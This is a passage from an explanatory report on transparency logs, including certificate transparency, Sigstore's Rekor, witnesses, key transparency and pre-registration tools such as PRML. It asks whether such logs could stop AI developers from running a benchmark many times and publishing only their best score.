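An operator could get around these checks by showing different logs to different people, which engineers call a split view. Suppose it colludes with a developer and shows customers a log whose third entry gives a score of 87, while showing a regulator a log whose third entry gives 76. Each log has its own root, signed tree heads and valid proofs, so the customers and the regulator each check their version and find nothing wrong. They would discover the split only if they compared their signed tree heads and found two different roots for a log of eight entries.

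Laurie and colleagues left this problem unsolved. They mention that clients could compare tree heads with each other, a technique known as gossip, but call it an active area of research. Until it works, they say, people must treat each log as a trusted third party. Web browsers partly make up for this by requiring evidence from more than one log, so an authority would have to collude with several operators.

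Newer systems use witnesses, independent parties that countersign tree heads. According to the documentation of pkg.go.dev's *Witness* (2025), a witness countersigns a new tree head only if it extends the last one that witness signed. The witness can check this with a consistency proof and the last tree head, without storing or reading any entries, so running one takes few resources. The reader accepts only tree heads with enough countersignatures.

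The number of witness signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. If readers require signatures from k of the n witnesses, an operator with two versions of the log needs k signatures on each, or 2k in total. An honest witness signs only one version, so at least 2k − n witnesses must be dishonest and sign both. The operator therefore needs one dishonest witness if readers require signatures from three of five witnesses, and three if they require four of five. Requiring only two of five would offer no protection, because the operator could show one version to two honest witnesses and the other to two different ones.

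### Sigstore and signed models

Software developers already use a transparency log called Rekor. It is part of Sigstore, a project for signing open-source software and logging the signatures. In 2020 attackers planted malicious code in updates from the company SolarWinds, and that attack led to Sigstore, according to Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*.

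Sigstore lets developers sign software without having to guard a secret key for years, as they usually would. The developer's computer makes a new pair of keys for each signature. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or Microsoft one, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the new key to that account and is typically valid for only ten minutes. The developer signs the software's hash and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, which returns an inclusion proof. The developer can then throw the secret key away. Users receive the proof along with the software. *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* (Blauzvern and Martin-Jones, 2025) explains that users check that the signature is in the log, and that developers watch the log for signatures in their name that they did not make.

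Sigstore lists several large software repositories among its adopters, including PyPI for Python packages in 2024 and Maven Central for Java packages in 2025. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* describes a new version of the log, released in October 2025. Version 2 stores the tree as fixed files that are easy to copy and to read in bulk, and it starts a new log each year. An upload takes a few seconds because the software waits until the entry is in the tree before returning the proof. Sigstore planned to move everyone to version 2 but changed its plans in 2026. According to Sigstore's *Rekor evolution*, the old version will remain the default "for the foreseeable future", partly because software that uses Sigstore will soon need other disruptive changes to withstand quantum computers. Version 2 runs alongside it as an option.

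The chipmaker NVIDIA chose the new version for its AICR project because of monitoring. Its engineers wanted to search Rekor for signatures under AICR's name that no AICR release had produced, since these would mean that someone had taken over the project's account. The old log can't be searched by that kind of identity, so they would have had to read its billions of entries. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* reports that the scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. Reading the new log is about a hundred times faster, and a single process can keep up with its growth. Monitoring is becoming easier for smaller projects too. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) offers a ready-made monitor that anyone with an account on the code-sharing site GitHub can run, though a service that sends alerts to subscribers was still a proposal.

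It is less clear how well the public log guards against split views. When Sigstore released version 2, it promised to add built-in witnessing "soon". NVIDIA describes witnessing as part of version 2, but neither account names any witnesses.

AI developers have begun to sign models in the same way. Meiklejohn and colleagues released software that hashes a model, signs the hash and enters the signature in Rekor. Because model files are so large, it splits them into one-gigabyte chunks, hashes each chunk and then hashes the list of hashes. The largest model they tried, Llama 3.1 405B, is about 2.3 terabytes and took 32 minutes on a powerful server, with signing and logging taking less than a second. A 14-gigabyte model took 1.4 seconds in total. An evaluation log would need the same hash of the weights, but a developer would have to compute it only once for each version of a model, which would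 take little computing compared with running the evaluation.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has since turned the method into a standard, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) introduced in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF also describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that signs models automatically when people upload them. Automatic signing could matter a great deal, because few people sign models when it takes effort. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site, used the site's older signing feature.

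However, a signed model isn't necessarily logged. The OpenSSF project lets publishers sign through Sigstore or with an ordinary key pair, and a signature made with a key pair need not appear in any log. Even a logged signature only assures users that they have the same version of the model as everyone else. As Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge, it gives them no information about what the model does.

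A developer could already use Rekor for evaluation reports, since it accepts signatures on any file. Rekor would store a hash of the report, the signature and the signer's identity, but not the report itself. A reader could check a published report against the log, but a monitor could not see the score in an unpublished one. A log built for evaluations could avoid this by storing the scores openly, as in the eight-entry example.

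### What the proofs establish

A reader who has the third entry, its proofs and a countersigned tree head can establish five things. The last four require her to trust something besides the hash function and the signatures.

| What she can establish | How | What she has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The entry exists in the log | An inclusion proof against a signed tree head | Nothing more |
| It was there by a certain time | The date of the earliest tree head that covers it | The clock of the operator, of a witness, or her own |
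| Nobody has changed or removed it since | A consistency proof from that tree head to the newest one | That she has the real earlier tree head |
| Everyone else sees the same entry | Countersignatures from enough witnesses | That too few witnesses are dishonest to sign two versions |
| The developer signed it | The signature on the entry | That the key is the developer's and nobody stole it |

She can't establish that the entry is true. A certificate in a web log is the same document that browsers rely on, whereas an evaluation entry is a developer's account of a test run on its own computers. A developer that never ran the test could enter a score of 95, and every proof would still be valid. It could also run the test honestly on one model and enter the hash of another. The log would make such a lie riskier, because the developer could not remove the entry if somebody with access to the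 model later showed that the score was impossible. But the operator, the witnesses and the monitors see only what the developer sends, and this developer sent only the run that scored 87, not the other four.

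## Why does a logged result not show that there were no other runs?

The developer that logged its 87 and kept back four other scores made one entry instead of five. It could do this without tampering with the log or deceiving the log's operator or the witnesses. No check that looks only at the log can reveal the missing four.

### One run or twenty

A developer whose model averages 80 on a 100-question test, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, could log and publish a score of 84 after one run or after 20. In the first case, it gets lucky on its only run. In the second, it uses a different seed for each run, and the best run happens to have the same seed and answers as the only run in the first case. The developer deletes the other 19 runs, then logs the best one and publishes its score.

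The developer submits the same entry whether or not there were other runs. If everyone else's entries are the same too, so are the tree, the root and all the proofs.

| | World with one run | World with 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion proof | Valid | Valid |
| Consistency proof | Valid | Valid |
| Witnesses' countersignatures | Valid | Valid |
| Developer's signature | Valid | Valid |
| Score when the reader marks the answers herself | 84 | 84 |
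| Runs that took place | 1 | 20 |

The reader can check every row except the last. Twenty runs take longer than one, but the reader cannot see the extra time in the log either, because the date on a tree head shows only that the entry existed by that date.

A reader can't tell from the score alone whether there were other runs. If she already knew that the model averages 80, a score of 84 would give her good reason to be suspicious, because a single run reaches 84 about 2% of the time, while the best of 20 does so about 37% of the time. But she is reading the log to find out how good the model is, and 84 would be an ordinary score for an honest single run of a model that averages 84. If she had access to the model, she could run the test many times herself to find the average, but that evidence would come from outside the log.

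Let R be the set of runs of this test that took place, and L the set of runs in the log. An inclusion proof shows that the published run is in L, and a consistency proof shows that L has only grown since an earlier date. If all the entries are true, every run in L is also in R, or L ⊆ R. To conclude that the published run was the only one, the reader needs the reverse, R ⊆ L, which means that every run that took place is in the log. This property is called completeness. If the log had it, the reader could count the entries to find out how many runs there were.

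Any check of the log is a function f of L. The two worlds have different sets R but the same L, so f(L) is the same in both. If the check involves chance, it is equally likely to raise an alarm in both. More witnesses or a stronger hash function would make the reader surer of what L contains but would give her no information about the rest of R. A monitor that downloads every entry and rebuilds the root can confirm that it has the whole log, but not that the log includes every run.

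If a developer logs two runs but tells customers that it made only one, anyone can use the log to prove the claim false. But the log can never confirm that a developer made only one run.

### Why unlogged certificates are useless

Web certificates have the same problem. A certificate authority can sign a certificate without logging it, and nobody will find that certificate by reading the logs. The system still works because an unlogged certificate is of little use to its holder.

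Google's engineers planned for browsers to enforce the logging of certificates, because a certificate is useful only when a browser accepts it. Laurie and Langley (2011), in *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability*, wanted to make it impossible, "or at least very difficult", for an authority to issue a certificate without the domain owner's knowledge. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, the first version of the standard, expected that browsers would eventually refuse unlogged certificates, which would force authorities to log every certificate they issued.

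Chrome, Safari and Firefox now accept a certificate only if it appears in at least two logs that the browser trusts, according to *Keeping the Internet fast and secure* (2025) by Cloudflare, an internet company that runs some of the logs. In practice, the browser checks for the logs' signed promises to include the certificate. Cloudflare counts more than 17 billion certificates logged since 2013.

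When an attacker tricks an authority into issuing a certificate for a bank's website, the bank can find the certificate if it is logged, and the victims' browsers reject it if it isn't. The attacker therefore gains much less than those who attacked DigiNotar did in 2011.

The logs should contain nearly every certificate that works in a major browser, and those are the ones that matter to the public. They may lack certificates that nobody used, and software that doesn't check for logging would still accept an unlogged one.

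Browser enforcement also does not depend on the authority's own records, which may be incomplete. Laurie's article *Certificate Transparency* reports that investigators found at least 531 fraudulent DigiNotar certificates, and that the final count may never be known because DigiNotar had no record of some of them. A browser that requires logging would reject an unlogged certificate whether or not the authority knew it existed.

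*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes a newer design that makes logging part of the certificate itself. According to Cloudflare, each authority would run a log of exactly the certificates it issues. In the common case, a website would send an inclusion proof instead of the authority's signature used in today's certificates, so the authority could not issue a usable certificate without logging it.

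Evaluation runs have no equivalent of the browser, which must accept a certificate for it to be useful. A run is useful to the developer as soon as it sees the score. Even if customers, journals and leaderboards all ignored unlogged scores, the developer with five runs would log only the 87 it wanted to publish. It would have no need to log the other four, because it had already used them to learn that 87 was its best score.

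Such an agreement would still be worth having, because the log would record every later change to a published figure. Forlini could compare versions of OpenAI's Astra announcement only because an archive had saved them, whereas a log would keep every version. But the agreement would make the log complete only for published runs, so it would not reveal the unpublished runs that selective reporting leaves out.

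### Proving that an entry is absent

Some systems can prove that an entry is not in a record, which seems closer to what the reader needs. The best-known example is in encrypted messaging, where the company's server tells each phone which encryption key belongs to which account. A dishonest server could hand out its own key and read the messages. Under key transparency, the company publishes the keys in a public map with one current entry per account, so users can check that everyone else sees the right key for their account.

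The map is also a Merkle tree, but the hash of an account's name determines its position. With eight positions, as in the tree of eight evaluations, an account might belong at position 6. If nobody has registered it, that position holds an agreed marker for "empty". To prove this, the operator sends h5, h78 and h1234. The reader hashes the marker to get h6, combines it with the other three in the right order, and checks that the result is the root. A real map has so many positions that two accounts practically never share one. Almost all the positions are empty, and the reader can calculate the hashes of empty branches herself, so the proof stays about as short as an inclusion proof.

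In an evaluation map, the key could be a hash of the model, the test set and the configuration, and the operator could refuse to change a position once someone had filled it. A developer could then log only one score for each configuration, and could not replace a 78 with an 87 a week later.

It could, however, run the test five times first and then fill the position with 87, because the rule limits only the number of entries. Similarly, a company might claim that it has never tested a model's ability to break into computer networks and offer a proof that the map has no entry for such a test. The proof would be valid even if the company had run that test every day for a month, because it shows only what is missing from the map. Key transparency works because phones take their keys from the map, so a key that isn't in it never gets used, much as a browser won't use an unlogged certificate.

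The developer can also get around the limit by making a new key. Changing the seed from 41 to 42 changes the hash of the configuration and gives an empty position. If seeds are 32-bit numbers, the developer has more than four billion to choose from. If the operator left the seed out of the key, the developer could get a new key by adding a comma to the prompt. If the operator left out the whole configuration, the developer could change the last digit of one of the model's billions of weights, which would change the model's hash but almost certainly have no noticeable effect on its behaviour.

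A key made only of the developer's name, the product's name and the benchmark would be much harder to evade. But with one entry per key, a developer that found a bug in its harness could not log the corrected score, and the log could not hold all twelve of Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3. It would be better to file all of a developer's entries for one benchmark under a single key. A reader could then ask for the whole list, with proof that the operator had left nothing out, but the list would still include only the runs that the developer chose to log.

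### Signing a statement of completeness

A log can't show that it is complete, but the developer could promise that it is. *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026) proposes a format for such promises. It is an individual's draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and the IETF has not endorsed it. It describes registers in which companies list the AI systems they use, with evaluations as one kind of event in a system's history. Reilly points out that an inventory proves only what somebody wrote down, so he asks the register's operator to sign a "Register Completeness Attestation" at least every quarter.

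The same format would suit evaluation runs. The attestation has six required fields, and the invented developer might fill them in like this:

- **Scope:** every run of this model version on this benchmark, by staff or contractors
- **Discovery method:** a search of the job records on the company's computing cluster
- **Period:** 1 January to 31 March
- **Known gaps:** runs on employees' own machines
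- **Count:** one run, in the log as of the tree head of 31 March
- **Signed for by:** the head of evaluations

The dishonest developer could sign the same statement after five runs, and a reader again could not tell this case from the honest one. The reader can check the stated count only against the log, and the two will match. Reilly accepts this, writing that registers "cannot detect a determined liar" but can make the lie "fixed in time and attributable".

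A signed statement that there were no other runs would be an improvement. If the developer had only logged the 87 and someone later leaked a list of five jobs from its cluster, the developer could reply that it had never claimed to have run the test only once. If it had signed the statement, it would not have that excuse, and a customer or regulator would have a dated, signed false statement to act on. Some people who would leave a run unmentioned would hesitate to sign a false statement about it. How many would hesitate probably depends on the penalty and on how likely a leak is.

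An honest statement can also be wrong. DigiNotar could not have signed an accurate statement after the attack, because it did not know what its own systems had issued. AI developers run evaluations across many teams and machines, so a search of one cluster's records may miss some runs. Reilly tells readers to treat a register as weak evidence of completeness if its operator relied only on people declaring their own systems, and to compare it with independent signs such as spending and network traffic.

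The developer also chooses the scope. A scope of "every run of the released model" would leave out the 27 private variants that Singh and colleagues counted from Meta before Llama 4. The limit would at least be in writing, so a reader could ask why the company chose it. The reporting template that Reuel and colleagues propose includes questions about whether evaluators ran the test on earlier versions of the model without reporting it, and how they dealt with the risk of selective reporting. If evaluators signed and logged their answers, the answers would carry some of the same liability.

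Reilly thinks the most likely failure of his design is that people will mistake a verified register for evidence that a company manages its AI systems well. He wants software to avoid words such as "compliant" and "safe" when displaying the results. An evaluation log would run a similar risk if its website put a green tick beside the 87.

### Four conditions for closing the gap

Certificate logs come close to completeness because of several features that a voluntary log of evaluations lacks. To close the selective-reporting gap, an evaluation log would have to meet four conditions:

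1. A run outside the log is impossible, or worthless to the developer.
2. The entry goes into the log before the developer sees any of the result.
3. Readers can recognise all of a developer's entries as its own.
4. Someone reads the log and counts unfinished entries against the developer.

If all four conditions were met, readers could tell how many runs there were, though the developer could still log a false score. A developer that missed even one of them could hide runs.

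**Runs outside the log.** If the first condition isn't met, the developer can run the test 20 times in private with different seeds, then announce in the log that it is about to run the test with the seed that did best. If its software reproduces results exactly, it gets the same score again, and the log contains one run, announced in advance and completed. This would not work if somebody else drew the seed after the announcement, since luck with other seeds would not carry over. The developer could still gain from trying different prompts in private, because a prompt that suits the model will usually suit it next time too. The first condition is the hardest to meet because the developer owns the computers and often has the questions.

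The second condition, that a run is logged before its results are known, matters even when every finished run goes into the log automatically. A developer that watches the answers come in could stop a run after 60 questions if the score looked bad, and the run would never reach the log. Certificate authorities can meet a similar condition by logging a "precertificate" before they issue a certificate. It contains a deliberate flaw that makes browsers reject it. The 2013 standard by Laurie and colleagues treats the precertificate as a binding statement of intent to issue the certificate, so wrongly issuing the first counts as wrongly issuing the second.

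Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, applies the idea to AI. SCITT is an IETF design for logs of signed statements, and Kamimura's proposal, another individual draft, concerns AI systems that refuse harmful requests. The system logs an ATTEMPT when a request arrives, before it checks whether the request is safe. It must then log exactly one outcome, which can be DENY, GENERATE or ERROR. If everything is in order,

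number of ATTEMPTs = DENYs + GENERATEs + ERRORs

and an ATTEMPT without an outcome stands out. An evaluation log could use a "start" entry with the configuration and scoring rule, followed by a result or an explanation of why the run failed. Five starts and one result would reveal four missing scores. Fixing the scoring rule at the start would also prevent the developer from trying several rules on the same answers and logging the best score.

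Kamimura notes that deleting an ATTEMPT together with its outcome leaves the equation true, so the log itself has to prevent deletion. A request that the system never logged leaves no trace, and Kamimura adds that secure hardware does not by itself prove that every request was logged. In the latest version of the draft, Kamimura withdraws an earlier claim that logging attempts first "prevents" selective logging and says only that it makes some selective logging detectable. Kamimura knows of no outside implementation of the design.

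**Recognising a developer's entries.** A developer could log five starts and five results under five names, perhaps through a contractor or a subsidiary, and publish only the 87. Each name would have one start and one result, so no run would look unfinished. Certificate logs guard against this by storing the whole chain of signatures behind each certificate, so that an authority can't avoid blame by submitting only part of it. An evaluation log that accepted entries only from registered signers would still need rules on whose runs count as the developer's. Hashes of the weights can't identify all of a developer's runs, because a trivially altered copy of a model has a new hash. On Chatbot Arena, where models appear under invented names before release, Singh and colleagues could attribute the private variants only by asking the models who had trained them.

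Kamimura leaves the counting to auditors because the log's operator does not enforce the equation. An evaluation log would also need a deadline, or a developer could claim for years that an embarrassing run was still in progress. It would need a rule for what an unfinished entry means, too. If the log showed four unfinished entries beside the 87, a reader could treat the score as the best of five, and correcting for five runs would lower her estimate to about 82. That may be unfair to a developer whose server crashed four times, but it would give developers a reason to report what happened to every run.

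On the web, domain owners check the logs for false certificates. A bank knows which certificates it requested, so it can recognise a false one with certainty, and it has an obvious interest in looking. But nobody outside an AI company knows which runs it made. Rivals, journalists and customers could count unfinished entries, but they would have less reason to, since the test isn't theirs, and the company could always offer an innocent explanation that they couldn't check.

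## How have transparency logs fallen short in practice?

Even domain owners, who know which certificates they requested, can miss false ones in the logs. Cloudflare runs certificate logs and a monitor that alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, but took more than 18 months to notice false certificates for one of its own addresses.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Millions of devices use Cloudflare's public DNS resolver, at the address 1.1.1.1, to look up the numerical addresses of websites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for this address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said it had been testing its own systems and had entered the IP address by mistake. It put the certificates in public logs, where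 anyone could have found them.

On 1 September 2025 a post on the forum Hacker News pointed out a possible unauthorised certificate. Over the next two days Cloudflare received two reports through its official security channel, and its staff misjudged both. Cloudflare began to investigate on 3 September, after a third report appeared on a public mailing list. By then Fina had cancelled nine of the certificates, some within minutes of issuing them, but the other three were still valid.

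Cloudflare admits that its monitoring failed in three ways. It didn't send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Its filters were too weak to separate false certificates from the huge number Cloudflare requests legitimately, and there were too many for staff to check by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, Cloudflare had not switched them on for all of its domains.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android don't trust Fina by default, though Microsoft did. But Cloudflare calls the discovery "a lucky one", because most DNS software does not check for logging and would have accepted the certificates even if they had not been logged. Ristic (2026) points out in *The Certificate Transparency Visibility Gap* that the industry's main rules for issuing certificates do not require logging.

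*silentct* (Dahlberg, 2025) presents a monitor that reduces noisy alerts by trusting the systems an owner uses to request certificates and alerting the owner only to certificates it does not expect. A developer could use the same method to watch an evaluation log for forged results, but outsiders could not, because they have no list of the developer's real runs.

### Monitors that miss entries

Few domain owners read the logs themselves. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* that reading them in 2018 meant downloading about 28 GB a day, even from the smallest set of logs that would cover the certificates Chrome accepted. By 2024 the figure was about 85 GB, according to slides from the NDSS security conference (2024). Most owners therefore rely on search services run by other organisations.

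Li and colleagues tested five of these services on the 1,000 most popular websites. No complete list of certificates existed, so they pooled the results of all five and counted what each had missed. The best service missed 12.6% of the certificates and the worst 52.3%. The services did much better on less popular sites, where the best missed as little as 0.1%.

Andrew Ayer, who founded SSLMate, one of the five services, disputes these findings. When Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, asked on a mailing list whether anyone had fixed the problem, Ayer replied that the researchers had read only the first of several pages of results and had counted certificates that browsers would reject anyway. He said they could not name one valid certificate that his service had missed. Ayer has a commercial interest, but his objections are specific, and they make the study's 47.1% figure for SSLMate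 hard to rely on.

They do not explain the results of a smaller experiment in the same study. The researchers obtained 102 certificates for their own domains, so they knew what a complete result would be. Four services returned every certificate within eight hours, but Facebook's service was still missing 21 of them about four weeks later.

A newer study, *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024), followed six services for 52 days in early 2020. Each failed at some point to return between 8.4% and 65.7% of the certificates. Some were only late. The service crt.sh eventually returned all the certificates it had missed, nearly always within six days. Others were missing because of bugs. One service treated capital and small letters as different, so a search for "www.facebook.com" would not have found a false certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm".

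The researchers reported the bugs to the operators, and these figures are now more than six years old, so they are weak evidence of how often today's services fail. But researchers are still finding new ways to hide certificates. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Analyzing Compliance and Complications of Integrating Internationalized X.509 Certificates* that unusual international characters can conceal some forged certificates from monitors, but they found no evidence that anyone had exploited this.

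Sun and colleagues propose that independent "watchers" regularly send the same searches to several services and investigate any differences in the results. An evaluation log might not need watchers, because it would be small enough for any interested reader to download in full and check against the signed root. A million entries of 300 bytes each would take up 300 MB.

### Logs that break

In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures of certificate logs from 2016 to 2025. Sixteen were fatal, meaning the log could not continue.

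| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| The log promised to add certificates and never did | 6 | 6 |
| The log added certificates later than promised | 5 | 0 |
| The log was offline for several days | 5 | 3 |
| The log signed tree heads that contradicted each other | 4 | 4 |
| The log lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry did not match the tree | 1 | 1 |
| Someone compromised the log's signing key | 1 | 1 |

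A single flipped bit can ruin a transparency log. On 30 June 2021 Ayer's monitor found that the entries in Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert, did not produce the root that the log had signed. According to his post *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), one bit in the hash of entry 65,562,066 had flipped, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray, and the log had built its tree on the wrong hash.

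DigiCert could not repair its log, which contained a wrong hash. It would have had to either find a certificate that matched that hash, which is infeasible, or sign a second root for the same number of entries, as a dishonest operator would. DigiCert stopped adding entries, and browsers stopped treating the log as current.

Certificates already in Yeti 2022 kept working because browsers require evidence from more than one log. Chrome applied the same principle when another DigiCert log failed in 2025. The failed log's earlier promises would still count if a certificate also had one from a log in good standing (Ibarra Lopez, 2025, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*).

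Some damage to a log can be repaired if somebody has a copy. In 2022 the certificate authority Let's Encrypt found 370 corrupted entries in its own log. According to its incident report, *Oak 2022* (2022), it recovered the correct data for all of them from a copy that Google kept.

Ayer traces many of the failures to logs that accept certificates before adding them to the tree, and to databases that are hard to repair. He recommends that a log give no receipt until it has signed and stored a tree head covering the entry, that it keep its data in fixed files, and that its software guard against configuration mistakes. He estimates that these changes would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. The second version of Rekor already follows the first two recommendations.

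Evaluation logging could also copy the web's use of several logs, but it would need a stricter rule. Each run would have to go into every log, or readers would have to search them all. Otherwise, a developer could enter the best of its five runs in the log that customers read and the other four in a log that nobody read.

### Contradictory logs and missing witnesses

A split view, in which an operator deliberately shows different logs to different people, would leave contradictory tree heads as evidence. Ayer lists four cases of contradictory tree heads, but all seem to have been accidents. In 2016 an operator reused a log's key for a test log. In 2017 another made mistakes while recovering a database, and in 2020 an operator connected a test log to its live system, which ruined two logs.

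His list can include only contradictions that somebody noticed. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) describes a related attack, in which a log signs a promise to include a certificate and then leaves it out. Monitors that read the log won't detect the omission unless they also see the promise. Ayer's tally includes six logs that broke such promises, which he attributes to faulty or badly designed software. Sun and colleagues note that some browser makers, including Google for Chrome, check on behalf of their users that logs have kept their promises.

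An evaluation log could prevent this attack by returning an inclusion proof instead of a promise to include the entry. Independent witnesses are the known remedy for split views, but neither Sigstore nor NVIDIA names any in its account of the new Rekor. Anyone choosing a log for evaluations in 2026 should therefore check which organisations countersign it, whether they are independent of the operator, and how many signatures readers' software requires.

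### What an entry gives away

Certificate logs already reveal information that companies would rather keep private. A company that gets a publicly trusted certificate for an internal server also publishes the server's name. Some certificates hide part of the name behind question marks, but Sun and colleagues found that two of the six services they studied missed both such certificates in their sample.

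An evaluation log would hold more sensitive information than existing transparency logs do. A new model's first entry could reveal its existence to rivals months before its launch. An entry showing that a model did well on a test of bioweapons knowledge could help thieves choose which model to steal.

Hashing hides a model's weights or a secret set of questions, but it doesn't hide which public benchmark a developer ran, because anyone can hash the benchmark's files and look for that hash in the log. A score is also easy to recover from its hash because it has few possible values.

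As with any short document, the remedy is to add a random string, called a salt, before hashing. With a random 128-bit salt, someone testing a guess of 87 would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ salts.

Salting has to follow two rules:

- **A new salt for every value.** If a developer used the same salt throughout, equal scores would have equal hashes, and revealing one score would let anyone work out all the others.
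- **A fixed length.** Suppose the developer hashes the salt "abc" followed by the score 87. The string is "abc87", which is also the salt "abc8" followed by the score 7. Without a fixed length, the developer could later claim either score.

Salting keeps outsiders from guessing what was hashed, but it makes runs harder to count. If a developer uses a new salt for the model's hash in each entry, five runs of one model look the same as single runs of five models. The developer could leave its name and the benchmark readable and reveal the salts when it released the model. For a dangerous test, it could leave out the benchmark's name and give the salts only to a regulator. Either way, the log would need a deadline for revealing the salts. Otherwise, the developer could log all five runs, reveal only the one that scored 87, and say that the other entries concerned a different model.

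Salts also don't hide when a developer makes entries, and a burst of entries may reveal an approaching launch. The developer could instead put a week's runs into a separate Merkle tree and log only the root, but a reader who saw one run from that tree could not tell whether the tree contained one run or twenty. The developer would have to include the number of runs in the log entry and eventually reveal all of them.

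### Too many entries and nobody to read them

A developer that tests 50 checkpoints on 40 benchmarks, five times each, makes 10,000 runs. At 300 bytes each, they take up only 3 MB, but they are hard to interpret. On any one benchmark, the log would show 250 runs, most of them on half-trained models that the developer never meant to sell. A reader who treated the published score as the best of 250 would be unfair to an honest developer, and a dishonest developer could hide 20 attempts with the finished model among the other entries. The log's admission rules keep out junk from strangers, but they don't limit real entries from a registered developer.

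It would help if the developer labeled each run "development" or "final" before starting it, following the division that Carro and colleagues suggest. Readers could then ignore any published score from a development run, which would stop the developer from picking a lucky one afterwards and presenting it as the official result. The developer could still label 20 runs as final, but readers would have only those 20 to count instead of 250.

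Someone would still have to count the runs in an evaluation log, but a searchable copy would make that easier. In October 2025 Blauzvern and Martin-Jones announced a public copy of this kind for Rekor, a software log, because researchers had previously needed to download and process every entry themselves. With a similar copy of an evaluation log, a journalist could list all of one company's logged runs on a benchmark in seconds. She would have to trust whoever made the copy, unless she or someone else recomputed the log's root hash from it and compared the result with the signed one.

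A searchable copy of a log doesn't oblige anyone to search it or entitle anyone to an answer about an unfinished run. An evaluation log would need to give that duty and that right to a specific body, such as a regulator or an auditor the developers fund jointly. It would also need a rule for what happens after someone reports a problem. In the 1.1.1.1 case, Cloudflare had two correct reports in its own system before it started to investigate, even though it had every reason to act on them.

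## Does committing to an evaluation before running it close the gap?

Counting a developer's entries in an evaluation log helps readers only if the developer made those entries before it knew the scores. A developer can do this by publishing a hash of the evaluation plan before the run and the plan itself afterwards. Free software for this appeared in 2026, but very few people use it.

### Commit, run and reveal

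PRML, short for Pre-Registered ML Manifest, is a file format by Cüneyt Öztürk for writing down what a model must achieve in a test before anybody runs it. Every PRML file has nine required fields:

- the version of the format, an identification number, the date and the name of whoever makes the claim
- the test set, with its hash
- the metric (such as accuracy), a comparator (such as "at least") and a threshold
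- the seed

Suppose the invented developer commits, in a file, to an accuracy of at least 0.85 on its 100 questions with seed 4. Öztürk's tool falsify puts the file in a standard form, so that the order of its lines doesn't affect the hash, and then hashes it. The developer can then send the file to a public registry, which gets a timestamp for the hash and can also enter it in Rekor, the software log.

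The timestamp follows the RFC 3161 standard, under which a trusted authority signs a statement tying a hash to a time. According to IETF's *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), a draft of an alternative method, the security of an RFC 3161 timestamp depends on the authority's secret key, its continued operation and the certificates behind its signature. The Rekor entry adds an inclusion proof. In Öztürk's example, both services belong to Sigstore, so the two pieces of evidence aren't fully independent.

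The developer now runs the test and publishes the file and the score, and anyone can check them with the software. The software returns PASS if the score meets the threshold, FAIL if it doesn't, and TAMPERED if the file no longer matches the recorded hash. In the project's example, a score of 0.934 passes a threshold of 0.85, but lowering the threshold to 0.80 after committing produces TAMPERED.

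Fixing the metric in advance matters as much as fixing the threshold. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a post on a statistics blog, gives the example of predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model can be nearly 100% accurate at predicting whether a post will get at least ten shares, because few posts do, yet explain only about 35% of the variation in the number of shares.

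A commitment binds the developer only to what the file specifies. None of PRML's nine required fields identifies the model or its prompts. A developer could commit, try 20 prompts on the same questions with the same seed, publish the best score and still get a PASS. Öztürk's add-on for Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, records more. The example in falsify's *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* commits to the claim that a named version of Anthropic's Claude will refuse at least 95% of 500 harmful requests. It records the model version, sample size and seed, but not the temperature or the wording of the prompts.

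According to Öztürk, a receipt shows that the file existed no later than the timestamp and that a later copy is identical. It doesn't show that the run happened after the timestamp, that the reported score is true, or that the threshold was sensible. He has called the missing link between the plan and the run the main remaining technical gap. The tool has since gained "linkage" commands, but the project's page still lists the order of plan and run among the things a receipt doesn't show.

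The software also needs outside checking. In *independent cryptographic review of prml* (2026), a request for funding, Öztürk explains that he wrote all four versions himself, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. He wants an outsider to try to break them, for instance by opening one sealed commitment as two different plans.

An assurance firm argued that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing begins, which Öztürk considers the strongest objection to the idea. When a client and an outside assessor agree on a plan, neither can loosen the criteria without the other knowing, so a hash adds little for them. It does help a third party, such as a regulator, who later wants to check the plan's date without relying on the assessor's word. It also helps when a developer tests its own model, because there is no outside assessor to object.

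### Registering late

As with a log, the invented developer could find in private that seed 4 scores 87 and only then register a plan with seed 4 and a threshold of 85. If the software reproduces results exactly, that plan is certain to pass. Judging by the developer's five scores, a single run would reach 85 only about 14% of the time, but at least one of five runs would do so about half the time.

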